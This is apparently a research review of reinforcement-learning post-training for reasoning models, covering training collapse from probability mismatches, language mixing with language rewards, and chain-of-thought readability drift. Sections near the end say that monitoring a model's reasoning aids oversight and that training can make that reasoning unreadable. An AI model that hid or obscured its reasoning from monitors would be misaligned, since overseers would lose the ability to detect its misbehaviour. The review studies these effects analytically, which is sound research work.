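Zhang and colleagues prevented the collapse by reducing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. They halved it at regular intervals, down to a tenth of its original value. Starting at step 125 or 204 worked, but starting at step 250 only delayed the collapse. Switching to a number format with finer precision did not help.

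Large updates and the numerical mismatch in the VeXact result could both be part of the same process, although the two studies seem to conflict. The mismatch distorts the updates, and the distorted updates may move the model to a state where the mismatch is larger. If so, either removing the mismatch or shrinking the updates would break the cycle.

The successful schedules began after the jump in length, so training could succeed even with responses three times as long. The jump may still have made training less stable. Researchers could test this by repeating the original run with responses capped at 1,000 tokens and measuring the mismatch per token.

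### Correcting the probabilities

Another remedy is to weight each token's update by the ratio

$$k=\frac{p_{\text{train}}}{p_{\text{sample}}}$$

where the two probabilities come from the training and sampling programs. This makes a token count for less if the sampling program chose it too often. A rare disagreement can produce a huge ratio, though, so developers limit it. Truncated importance sampling caps the ratio, while a method called IcePop ignores any token whose ratio falls outside a set range. The table uses a cap of 2 and a range of 0.5 to 2 for illustration.

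| Sampling probability | Training probability | Ratio | Weight with a cap | Weight with IcePop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.501 | 1.002 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 40 | 2 | 0 |

Yu and colleagues propose a cap that gets tighter as the training probability *p* rises:

$$\min\bigl(k,\ 1+\lambda(1-p)\bigr)$$

If λ is 1, the cap is 1.6 for a token with probability 0.4 and 1.01 for one with probability 0.99. The same numerical disturbance changes the ratio less for a high-probability token, so a fixed cap would miss many unusual differences in such tokens. This method had the highest average score across five mathematics benchmarks among the corrections compared on three mixture-of-experts models.

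All these weights correct the choice of the next token but not the text before it, so part of the build-up over long responses remains. In Zhang's experiments, most corrections delayed the collapse, and only a cap on individual tokens prevented it. In the VeXact study, combining such a cap with a rule that discards badly mismatched responses came closest to the run with no mismatch.

### Ring-Zero's stability tests

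Tang and colleagues tested several safeguards on their 104-billion-parameter model, including a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model. Training remained stable with the penalty, but when they removed it, the gap between the two programs' probabilities kept growing, entropy collapsed and the reward crashed. The team replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, as in R1-Zero's training.

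Removing the penalty let the policy drift, and the numerical mismatch grew as it drifted, so it is hard to separate the two as causes of garbled text. The penalty isn't always necessary. The team dropped it in the second stage of reinforcement learning, after fine-tuning the base model on shortened responses, and reported stable training.

Tang and colleagues say that fine-tuning on shortened responses reduced the mismatch, which they attribute partly to extreme length. But the fine-tuning started from the original base model, so it also undid the drift in the model's weights. Fine-tuning another copy of the base model on the full-length responses would show whether shortening them mattered.

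They also compared ways of handling the mismatch:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| No correction | Collapsed within about 800 steps |
| IcePop | Collapsed at around step 2,700 |
| Corrected ratio | Remained stable |

The corrected ratio is a token's probability under the current model, as computed by the training program, divided by the probability the sampling program gave that token when it generated the response. Tang and colleagues capped this ratio at 5.

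The VeXact study used the same ratio in GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B, and the training reward still fell to about 0.4. The ratio accounts for how the sampling program chose its tokens, but the update still improves the training program's version of the model. In the first ten steps of a smaller test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to their advantage. Ring-Zero also had a KL penalty, a different form of clipping and higher precision in two sensitive calculations, and its stability probably depended on some of these.

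The choice of algorithm mattered too. CISPO, which MiniMax introduced with M1, improved the reward fastest and was the least stable, followed by DAPO and then GRPO. The three differ in how strongly they can reinforce unlikely tokens. With a common clipping limit of 0.2, GRPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.012 within a batch. DAPO allows a larger increase. CISPO caps the weight of each token but never drops one from the update.

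Unlikely tokens can be valuable. MiniMax found that words such as "However" and "Wait" were rare in its base model, and that ordinary clipping excluded them from training after the first update on each batch. But larger updates on unlikely tokens also magnify numerical errors.

CISPO and DAPO lengthened responses faster than GRPO did. The longer responses may have caused their instability, or stronger updates to unlikely tokens may have caused both the length and the instability. Running all three algorithms with the same low token limit would help separate these explanations. If CISPO remained the least stable at equal lengths, length would not explain the difference.

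### Warning signs

Average reward can keep rising while the policy deteriorates, so it is a late signal of trouble. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a guide based on runs with one or a few graphics processors, Verma (2026) recommends checking several measures together. If entropy collapses and then explodes, Verma looks first at entropy, the spread of rewards and response length. If probability ratios spike in a mixture-of-experts model, Verma first checks the largest ratio and how evenly the model uses its experts.

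Other reports suggest more specific signs:

| Measure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Average response length | Tripled about 200 steps before collapse in the runs by Zhang and colleagues |
| Probability of correct responses | Fell for 60 steps while the reward was still rising in the run by Deng and colleagues |
| Responses with a badly mismatched token | Became more common as entropy rose in *LongCat-Next* |
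| Perplexity | Rose as endings became garbled in *MiniMax-M1* |

Averages can hide a few tokens with extreme mismatches. In one GRPO run in the VeXact study, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, yet the usual estimates of how far the policy had moved stayed nearly flat. The run partly recovered, then collapsed to almost zero after step 1,665. Tracking the largest mismatch in each batch, as well as the mean, would make such tokens easier to spot.

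None of these signs shows whether length is the cause. A developer could test this by saving a checkpoint shortly before a collapse and resuming training from it in several runs, each with a different limit on response tokens. If lower limits prevented the collapse even though the learning rate and the number of tokens per update were not reduced, length would be part of the cause. If every run failed at about the same step, the policy was probably deteriorating before its responses grew.

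## Why does the reasoning mix languages, and what does a language reward change?

Language mixing can appear in a training run that is otherwise going well. *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's first reasoning models, describes early experiments in which responses often combined English, Chinese and Russian words. The text was coherent, but the team considered the mixing undesirable for users.

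A reward for correct answers allows a model to mix languages because a solution in English and one in Chinese get the same score if both reach the right answer. Training can still push the model towards one language if responses in that language are correct more often.

Suppose a model writes 16 responses to a question in Ukrainian. Twelve reason in Ukrainian and 4 in English, and 3 in each language are correct. Under GRPO, each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The English responses average +0.77 and the Ukrainian ones −0.26, so the update makes English more likely even though the reward has no term for language. The next group will probably contain more English, which continues the shift.

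### The influence of pretraining data

Guo and colleagues suggest that R1-Zero may have mixed English and Chinese because its base model's pretraining data was mostly in those two languages. They did not test this, but results from other models are consistent with it.

In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek-R1, its distilled versions and several other reasoning models. When a question was in English or Chinese, the reasoning mostly stayed in that language. Questions in Arabic, French, Hindi and Japanese produced more mixing, often with English or Chinese. Final answers usually stayed in the question's language. Mixing also increased with difficulty, for example as the number of people in a logic puzzle rose from two to eight.

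*Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found a similar divide in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on mathematics problems. The model reasoned consistently in English and Chinese, but not in Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili or Telugu.

Wang and colleagues also examined the models' hidden layers with a method called the logit lens, which shows the token each layer would predict if it were the last. When R1-Distill-Llama-70B worked on Hindi puzzles, Latin script dominated most layers, and Hindi's own script appeared only in the final ones. On harder puzzles, Latin script became more common in both the hidden layers and the written reasoning. This fits the idea that the model relies on the languages it handles best, but a correlation over seven difficulty levels doesn't show that the hidden layers cause the mixing.

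### Mixing at different stages of training

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, compared models from different stages of training on Chinese and English versions of MATH-500. They removed formulas and standard mathematical terms, then looked for switches between the two languages. The models rarely used Chinese on the English problems, so the table covers only the Chinese problems.

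| Model | Main training | Responses with a switch | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining only | 14.8% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Worked examples and human preferences | 8.8% | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Verifiable rewards | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Verifiable rewards | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Verifiable rewards | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Verifiable rewards and a language reward | 27.1% | 0.38% |

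The instruction-tuned model mixed languages least, probably because people write and prefer responses in a single language. Most models trained with verifiable rewards mixed them more often. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these models usually go through other training stages, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

They also followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through a GRPO run. On English problems, the share of responses that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800. Mixed responses initially scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.28 for the others, so GRPO would have reinforced the mixing.

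Li and colleagues report that mixed-language responses consistently scored higher than single-language ones, but at step 1,200 the mixed responses scored 0.56 and the single-language ones 0.61. All the percentages for this run are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that they sampled only 64 responses at each checkpoint. If so, the reversal at step 1,200 depends on nine single-language responses. Mixing clearly increased during the run, but there is only weak evidence that higher scores caused the increase.

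### The language-consistency reward

To reduce mixing in R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, which is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

If the reasoning for an English question has 170 English words and 30 Chinese ones, the language reward is 170/200, or 0.85. The team added this number directly to the rest of the reward. The table leaves out the reward for format.

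| Response to an English question | Correctness | Language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all in English | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Correct, 15% Chinese words | 1 | 0.85 | 1.85 |
| Correct, all in Chinese | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, all in English | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With these weights, a correct solution entirely in the wrong language gets no more reward than an incorrect one in the right language. With a language reward of weight λ instead of 1, switching entirely to another language raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than λ.

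The language reward also affects questions that the model always answers correctly. When the reward measures only correctness, a group of 16 correct responses has no effect on the model. With the language reward added, if 15 of them are entirely in English and the other contains 2% Chinese words, that response gets an advantage of about −3.87, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A single wrong answer among 15 correct ones would get the same penalty.

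### DeepSeek's test of the reward

Guo and colleagues tested the language reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Language consistency gradually declined over about 5,000 training steps without the reward but stayed stable with it. Accuracy on AIME was about the same in both runs, while the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, was slightly lower with the reward. The team accepted the lower score because people prefer reasoning they can read.

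The results appear only as graphs. The axis for language consistency starts at 0.86, so most words apparently stayed in the target language even without the reward.

The model had already learned from the same readable, conversational examples that DeepSeek used to prepare R1 for reinforcement learning, and its reasoning still became less readable. Good examples can make a model's reasoning readable at first, but they don't stop later training from changing it.

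The reward did not eliminate language mixing from R1. In tests by Li and colleagues, R1 switched languages in more responses than R1-Zero did, which seems to contradict DeepSeek's account. They suggest that their use of temperature 0 might explain the difference.

The type of switching may also have changed. R1-Zero's mixed responses switched languages about twice each and R1's about 16 times, yet R1 used a smaller share of non-Chinese tokens overall. Apparently, R1-Zero wrote a few longer passages in English, while R1 inserted many short terms. A reward based on the share of words in the target language would have this effect, because a long foreign passage lowers the reward much more than a single foreign word does. R1 also went through other training, so the language reward may not be the only cause.

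### Cross-lingual Collapse

A model can also abandon the question's language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) uses the term Cross-lingual Collapse for reasoning that reverts to the language that dominated pretraining while accuracy rises. The researchers translated GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, into five languages, then used GRPO to train three small models on one language at a time.

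The table shows the results for Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian. Before training, at least 75% of the words in the reasoning were in the question's language in every case.

| Model | Language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words in the question's language after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | Chinese | 25.5% | 59.8% | 0.3% |
| OLMo2-1B | Korean | 6.6% | 46.5% | 14.3% |
| OLMo2-1B | Ukrainian | 7.4% | 45.2% | 0.3% |
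| Llama-3.2-3B | Chinese | 62.0% | 69.4% | 94.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Korean | 46.8% | 61.3% | 82.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ukrainian | 53.8% | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Chinese | 62.1% | 63.4% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Korean | 38.7% | 42.2% | 94.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8% | 39.7% | 99.3% |

OLMo2, which was pretrained mostly on English, switched to English in all three languages. Llama switched only in Ukrainian, and Qwen didn't switch in any. The researchers conclude that drift is worst in languages that are rare in pretraining data, but the results don't fit that pattern neatly. On Thai problems, Qwen's share of Thai words fell from 87% to 8%, while Llama's fell only from 94% to 84%.

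The gains in accuracy follow the switch to English more closely. Of the fifteen combinations of model and language, all those that switched to English gained at least 17 percentage points on GSM8K, and none of the others gained more than 16.3. In the Ukrainian run with Llama, accuracy rose sharply between steps 100 and 250, as English replaced Ukrainian.

Qwen could apparently have solved many more problems by switching to English too, since it solved 74% of them in English and only 35% in Ukrainian. One likely reason it did not switch is that GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples, and Qwen rarely sampled English. Before training, less than 1% of the words in its Ukrainian reasoning were English, compared with 16% for Llama.

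Harder problems can trigger a switch in the reasoning language. Qwen kept reasoning in Korean after 2,000 training steps on translated GSM8K alone. When the researchers added harder problems, its share of Korean words on the GSM8K test fell from 94.0% to 14.5%. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 47.5% on GSM8K and from 27.1% to 46.7% on MATH-500.

The researchers attribute the gains of collapsed models to their existing ability in English rather than to better reasoning in the new language. A test on a larger model, OLMo-2-7B, supports this. Before training on Chinese problems, the model solved 35.8% of the test problems only when they were in English and 46.4% in both languages. After training, these shares were 9.9% and 79.7%.

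The researchers also point out that, after training, 95.7% of the problems the model solved in Chinese were ones it could also solve in English. This is weaker evidence, because the share was already about 94% before training.

### What it costs to prevent the switch

The same study tried several ways to keep Llama reasoning in Ukrainian. A proportion reward adds 0.5 times the share of Ukrainian words to the reward for correctness. A threshold reward adds 0.5 if at least half the words are Ukrainian and the response has more than ten words. The word minimum prevents the model from earning the bonus with a very short text. Filtering discards any rollout that is at least half English and samples another.

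| Training method | GSM8K accuracy | Ukrainian words | English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 70.9% | 0.3% | 96.8% |
| Proportion reward | 62.5% | 81.6% | 16.4% |
| Threshold reward | 62.1% | 85.0% | 11.9% |
| Filtering | 63.8% | 88.0% | 13.0% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.8 | 65.6% | 81.2% | 16.0% |
| Problems in four languages | 63.5% | 79.6% | 19.0% |

All five methods prevented the collapse but lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points compared with the correctness reward alone. The model still improved by 8 to 12 points from its starting accuracy of 53.8% while reasoning mostly in Ukrainian. Roughly half of the 17-point gain under the correctness reward alone probably came from better problem-solving or formatting, and the rest from switching to English.

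The language reward's weight of 0.5 was large enough to remove the incentive to switch to English. If reasoning in English solves 71% of the problems, its expected reward is 0.71. Reasoning entirely in Ukrainian has an expected reward of 1.04, even at the original accuracy of 54%, because it always earns the 0.5 bonus.

Performance fell much less in DeepSeek's test, perhaps because its model switched languages less and benefited less from switching. The two studies also differ in model, tasks and the weight of the language reward.

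### Does switching within a response help?

Some researchers argue that mixing languages is useful because one language may express an idea more briefly or precisely. Li and colleagues found Chinese responses from QwQ-32B-Preview that used the English word "undefined", which takes one token, while the Chinese alternatives take two. Other responses switched to English for technical terms such as "polynomial long division", or for set phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer". Sometimes the model got stuck and switched entirely to English, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

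To test whether mixing languages affects accuracy, Li and colleagues forced the model to use one language by blocking every token from the other. They did not rely on comparing mixed and single-language responses because models mix more on hard problems, where they also make more mistakes. Restricting the model to Chinese lowered its accuracy on the Chinese version of MATH-500 by 5.6 percentage points, from about 91%. The same restriction raised accuracy on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance examination.

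These opposite results may depend more on which language suits the problems than on switching between languages. Without restrictions, the model did better on MATH-500 when the questions were in English (92.6%, compared with 90.6% in Chinese) and better on Gaokao Cloze when they were in Chinese (87.7%, compared with 84.3% in English). Consistent with this, blocking English lowered its MATH-500 score and raised its Gaokao Cloze score. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation for the Gaokao result.

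Blocking tokens could also do harm by itself. If the model is about to write an English term, the rule forces it to use a less likely word, and the rest of the reasoning has to continue from that word. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

They also tested individual language switches by generating the rest of a response with and without each one. For Gaokao Cloze, they collected 2,670 positions, including some where the model would not have switched on its own. About 76% of the switches had no effect on whether the answer was correct, 14% turned a wrong answer into a correct one and 10% did the reverse.

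The team then trained a small network to predict from the model's hidden states whether a switch would help, and used it to block or force switches. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on Gaokao Cloze. The Gaokao Cloze figure is uncertain because each test used only about 24 problems, so one extra correct answer would add about 4 points.

These experiments show that a language switch can help, but they don't support the paper's description of mixing as a deliberate strategy. Most switches made no difference, and the model's own pattern of switching did worse than Chinese alone on Gaokao Cloze.

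### Does reasoning in another language help?

There is stronger evidence that some models reason better when they use a language they know well for the whole response. Wang and colleagues restricted three distilled R1 models to particular scripts while they reasoned about logic puzzles, then let them write the answers in any script. For puzzles in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, restricting the reasoning to Latin or Chinese characters improved accuracy. With Latin script, accuracy on the Hindi puzzles increased by between 44% and 115% in relative terms. Restricting the reasoning to the question's own script gave the worst results.

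For questions in English, French and Chinese, restricting the reasoning to the question's own script made little difference, and forcing a different script lowered accuracy. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing only one, which is evidence against a general benefit from mixing. But script is only a rough guide to language, since a model restricted to Latin script can still reason in English about a French question.

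Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried two ways to make models think in the question's language. They either instructed the model to do so or inserted a short sentence in that language at the start of its reasoning. Models often reasoned in English despite the instruction, but usually continued in the language of the inserted sentence.

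The table compares accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions in four languages. After the instruction, at most 20% of the reasoning was in the requested language. After the inserted opening, the share was between 61% and 97%.

| Language | 7B model, instruction | 7B model, inserted opening | 70B model, instruction | 70B model, inserted opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 34% | 27% | 51% | 62% |
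| Korean | 38% | 23% | 74% | 74% |
| Swahili | 21% | 4% | 63% | 62% |
| Yoruba | 26% | 8% | 40% | 36% |

The smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, lost accuracy in all four languages. Its scores in Swahili and Yoruba were far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. The larger model, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, lost little or no accuracy and improved in Bengali. The models come from different families, so size may not explain the whole difference.

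The 70-billion-parameter model also improved in Hindi, from 65% to 75%. Wang and colleagues found that Hindi script gave the same model its worst results on logic puzzles, but the tasks and methods differ between the two studies. Blocking Latin script rules out every English term, while an inserted opening still allows English terms where they are useful. A developer who wants reasoning in the user's language may therefore lose less accuracy by allowing occasional foreign words than by banning them.

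### Later language rewards

For *Magistral*, Mistral translated 10% of its English training problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. A program removes formulas and code, then identifies the main language of the problem, the reasoning and the answer separately. If all three match, the response earns an extra 0.1. A few foreign words probably wouldn't change the result, whereas each one lowers DeepSeek's reward.

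The team reports that the model then followed the user's language with little mixing, kept its performance on reasoning tasks and could reason in languages beyond those in the translated problems. The report doesn't compare runs with and without the bonus.

Mistral's bonus is small compared with the 0.9 for a correct answer, so it outweighs the benefit of switching languages only if switching raises the chance of a correct answer by less than about 11 percentage points. Llama's accuracy on Ukrainian questions rose by 17 points when it switched to reasoning in English, so a bonus of this size might not have prevented that collapse. Mistral's model may have had less to gain from switching, and its standard instructions also told it to reason in the user's language.

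A reward for using the right language does not measure whether the reasoning is sound. *Think Natively* (2025) adds a reward that compares the reasoning with an English solution to the same problem. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, lists the key results in the English solution, such as equations and calculated values, and counts how many have a mathematical equivalent in the reasoning. If four out of five do, the score is 0.8. Fluent text in the right language is not enough to earn this reward, but a correct solution that uses a different method could get a low score.

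## Why does reasoning become hard to read, and is this inevitable?

Reasoning can stay in one language and still be hard to follow. It may lack structure, so a reader cannot tell where one step ends and the next begins. It may also use private shorthand. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", in the style of Anthropic's Claude models. It means only owners can merge. Reasoning can also use familiar words in odd ways. In one response from a small model they trained, the cost of a dog means the cost of grooming it.

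Stray fragments are the hardest to interpret. Reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5 includes the line "Ear illusions", and Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* quotes "synergy customizing illusions" from o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

Readability matters for oversight because monitoring a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring only its actions and outputs, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

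### How researchers measure readability

The most direct test is to ask people whether they can follow the text, but researchers often use models instead because they are cheaper. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models increasingly long opening parts of a solution, had them finish it each time, and averaged their accuracy. If a small model is right 20% of the time after a quarter of the text, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 80% after all of it, the score is 50%.

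They tested 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic problems, and scored only problems that all 12 had solved. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for helping weaker models | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
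| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

The results only partly support the claim in the paper's abstract that the highest-performing models rank lowest on this measure. GPT-OSS-120B fits the claim, but Kimi K2 Thinking contradicts it, and the overall correlation between accuracy and helpfulness to weaker models was only −0.39. The measure also tends to favour models that spell everything out, whereas a human reader might prefer Gemma's 686 tokens to OpenReasoning's 5,716. Adjusting for length, however, left the ranking fairly similar.

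A strong model can also grade the text. These grades can depend on how the graded model was run. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated an experiment on DeepSeek-R1 and changed only the company that hosted the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30.

Readable reasoning can still be wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that a reward for correct answers encourages text that helps produce them, but does not require the text to be a valid derivation. Readable text may also fail to reflect how the model reached its answer.

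Tang and colleagues showcase a solution that has clear, numbered steps but a gap in its argument. The model must divide the numbers 1 to 250 among eight groups to minimize a certain sum. It states that groups used in more terms of the sum should get smaller numbers, but then gives smaller numbers to a group used in four terms than to one used in six. The model's order gives a sum of 499, which is better than the 518 the stated rule would give, so the written argument does not explain the result.

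### Is drift the default?

Researchers disagree about why reasoning becomes unreadable and whether this is avoidable. Some think it happens by default because a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on readability. Others think training reinforced much of the odd text only because it appeared alongside correct answers. Still others think unreadable reasoning is avoidable because it depends mostly on the starting model and the training recipe.

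The case for drift as the default has four steps:

1. Many different texts can lead a model to the same answer, and only some of them are easy for a person to follow.
2. The reward treats all of these texts alike.
3. Training changes how the model writes anyway, as it learns new ways to solve problems.
4. Unless something else favours readable text, those changes can move away from ordinary language.

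*Tuning chain of thought on questions with verifiable answers* describes the second step differently, saying that the model's reasoning only has to persuade the model itself.

Sullivan and Koller turned the argument into a proof. They define language drift as

$$\text{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

where *x* is a question, π gives the model's probability of writing each combination of reasoning and answer, and *P* gives the probability that people would write it. The value is large when the model almost never writes things that people often write.

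Drift from human-like text provably has no upper limit when training only has to keep the expected reward from falling. The proof uses a hypothetical model that always gives the right answer after the least human-like text possible. Mixing more and more of this model into the original raises the expected reward while drift grows without limit. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples limits drift because it compares every token with the example text.

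Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the proof shows that such a model exists, not that training would find it. The proof also leaves out anything that keeps the model near its starting point, such as GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward, and conclude that developers cannot keep reasoning readable without losing performance. The proof does not support that conclusion, because drift, as they define it, measures more than readability. Suppose people solve a hard problem correctly 10% of the time and always write in clear English. A model trained to write only those correct solutions would be just as readable. But as its error rate fell from 1% to 0.01%, its drift would rise from about 3.8 to 8.0, only because it made people's mistakes less often. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested this part of the theory.

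### An experiment with three small models

They did test whether reinforcement learning leads to less readable text than fine-tuning. They used each method to train three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. Three other models then read part of each solution, without the question, and guessed its final answer. The score measures whether the guess matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

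| Starting model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning | Readability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 |

A negative difference means the text was harder to follow after reinforcement learning. The researchers compared versions of each model that had similar accuracy. For accuracy before training, a problem counts as solved if either the first or the last answer in the response was right.

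Reinforcement learning made the reasoning of Llama and Gemma less readable than fine-tuning did, but this did not happen with Qwen. Before training, Qwen could already solve most of the problems it got right afterwards, and much of its gain came from learning to stop after its answer. Sullivan and Koller therefore suggest that reasoning drifts from readable language when a model has to discover new behaviour. Separately trained copies of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following each other's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, so each run had apparently drifted in its own direction.

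The explanation is based on comparing one model with two others from different families. The fine-tuned models also had an advantage because they learned from readable worked solutions. The researchers did not score the base models' text, so the results don't show whether reinforcement learning made it worse or fine-tuning made it better.

### Vestigial reasoning

Odd text can also spread without being useful. Proponents of this idea call such text vestigial reasoning, after body parts that have lost their function. They explain it as follows:

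1. The model writes several responses to a question, and some include a word that has no effect on the answer.
2. Every token in a correct response gets the same positive advantage, including the useless word.
3. If the word happens to appear more often in correct responses than in wrong ones, training makes it more likely.
4. The reward gives the model no particular reason to drop the word later, so it can remain as a habit.

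In the earlier example of a group with 4 correct responses out of 16, each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one has −0.58. The word "illusions" happens to appear once each in four of the 16 responses. The table shows the sum of the advantages the word receives.

| Correct responses among the four | Chance | Total advantage for the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | −2.31 |
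| 1 | 48% | 0 |
| 2 | 22% | +2.31 |
| 3 or 4 | 3% | +4.62 or +6.93 |

In about a quarter of such groups, training makes the useless word more likely, but over many groups the gains and losses average out to zero. Chance can still make a word common or rare in a particular run, but its use rises steadily only if it is linked with something useful. For example, if the model tends to write "illusions" just before it tries a second method, and second methods often succeed, training reinforces the word along with the second method.

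An informal experiment supports the idea that a model can keep writing out its reasoning after it no longer needs to. A model learned to approve or deny loan applications under a hidden rule, such as one based on nationality. After training, it usually made the right decision even when the researchers forced it to answer immediately. But such rules are simple, and a model is much less likely to be able to solve a competition mathematics problem without writing anything down.

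Critics also replied that some of the examples came from models in unfamiliar situations, or from training that graded the reasoning as well as the answer. They expected ordinary training to remove most text that doesn't help, particularly when it penalizes long responses. Even without a length penalty, a token limit creates some pressure to be brief, which could explain why some models drop words such as "the" and "is".

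Some evidence suggests that unreadable text is useful. Sullivan and Koller cite an earlier study in which removing unreadable passages considerably reduced performance. However, a model that normally writes such passages may do worse without them simply because the edited text is unfamiliar. In Sullivan and Koller's own experiment, replacing a model's reasoning with different reasoning made its original answer much less likely. Those models relied on their reasoning as a whole, but the test doesn't show whether they needed the unreadable passages.

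### Shorthand that saves nothing

Reasoning may also become hard to read because models invent a compressed language to solve problems in fewer tokens. *The unintelligibility is ours* tested this idea on DeepSeek-V3.2, which DeepSeek trained with a length penalty. On puzzles about the order of events, the model began in fairly complete sentences and later dropped verbs and spaces. It also shortened the animal names in the puzzles.

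The abbreviations often saved no tokens. "Dog" is one token but "Dg" is two, and "Fish" is one token but "Fs" is two. One longer passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 written out in full. According to the essay, the model was imitating the hurried notes of people in its pretraining data. Another example in the essay is a Chinese phrase with the wrong character for a sound, a mistake people make when typing Chinese phonetically. A model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from human text.

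The token counts are good evidence against efficient compression in this passage, though one passage is a small sample. They do not rule out vestigial reasoning, which would also produce text that saves no tokens. Shorthand can also be hard to read even when it has a human origin, just as people can struggle to read their own old notes.

Commenters on the essay objected that o3's reasoning looks nothing like human notes. They pointed out that it used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times more often than ordinary web text does, so the odd examples were not just hand-picked. One commenter who had helped study o3 said that most of its extreme repetition appeared after later safety training, but that reinforcement learning had already changed how it used some words. If so, the repetition and the unusual word use had different causes.

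The essay's author agreed the odd words were common, but saw them as a flaw in OpenAI's training rather than a sign of where all models are heading. Another commenter found nothing as strange in models from other companies, including some more capable than o3. But newer models are not always more readable. Non-Latin script made up 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5, according to figures quoted in the comments from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex.

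### Ring-Zero's numbered steps

Ring-Zero is the main counterexample to the idea that reasoning inevitably becomes hard to read. Tang and colleagues report that their trillion-parameter model began to divide its reasoning into numbered steps with descriptive headings, and to check its results before answering. The prompt only told it to reason step by step, and the reward covered only correct answers and the required tags. Their 104-billion-parameter model needed a hand-designed reward before it developed structured formatting and self-checking.

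Tang and colleagues conclude that scale makes such rewards unnecessary, but they compared only two model sizes, so the evidence is limited. The larger model may also have learned the format from its pretraining data, since numbered headings are common in textbooks and chatbot answers. Reinforcement learning could then have strengthened this readable format. Tang and colleagues similarly trace slang in the model's reasoning, such as "brain fart", to internet forums. They also say that straightforward zero RL often produced poorly structured text, so scale alone is probably not enough.

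To test readability, Tang and colleagues compared Ring-Zero with GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen3.5-397B on all 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. They gave a judge model each problem with two solutions in random order, and it picked the clearer one or declared a tie. The criteria were whether each step followed from the last, whether the solution explained why each result held, and whether it contained false or unsupported claims. They report "dominant win rates" for Ring-Zero against all four models.

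The random order prevents the judge from favouring whichever solution comes first, but the judge may still rate a solution with tidy headings above one that a person would find easier to follow. It was told to ignore whether the final answer was correct but to mark down incorrect intermediate results, so the test partly measures accuracy. Tang and colleagues also tested their own model, did not name the judge and used no human readers.

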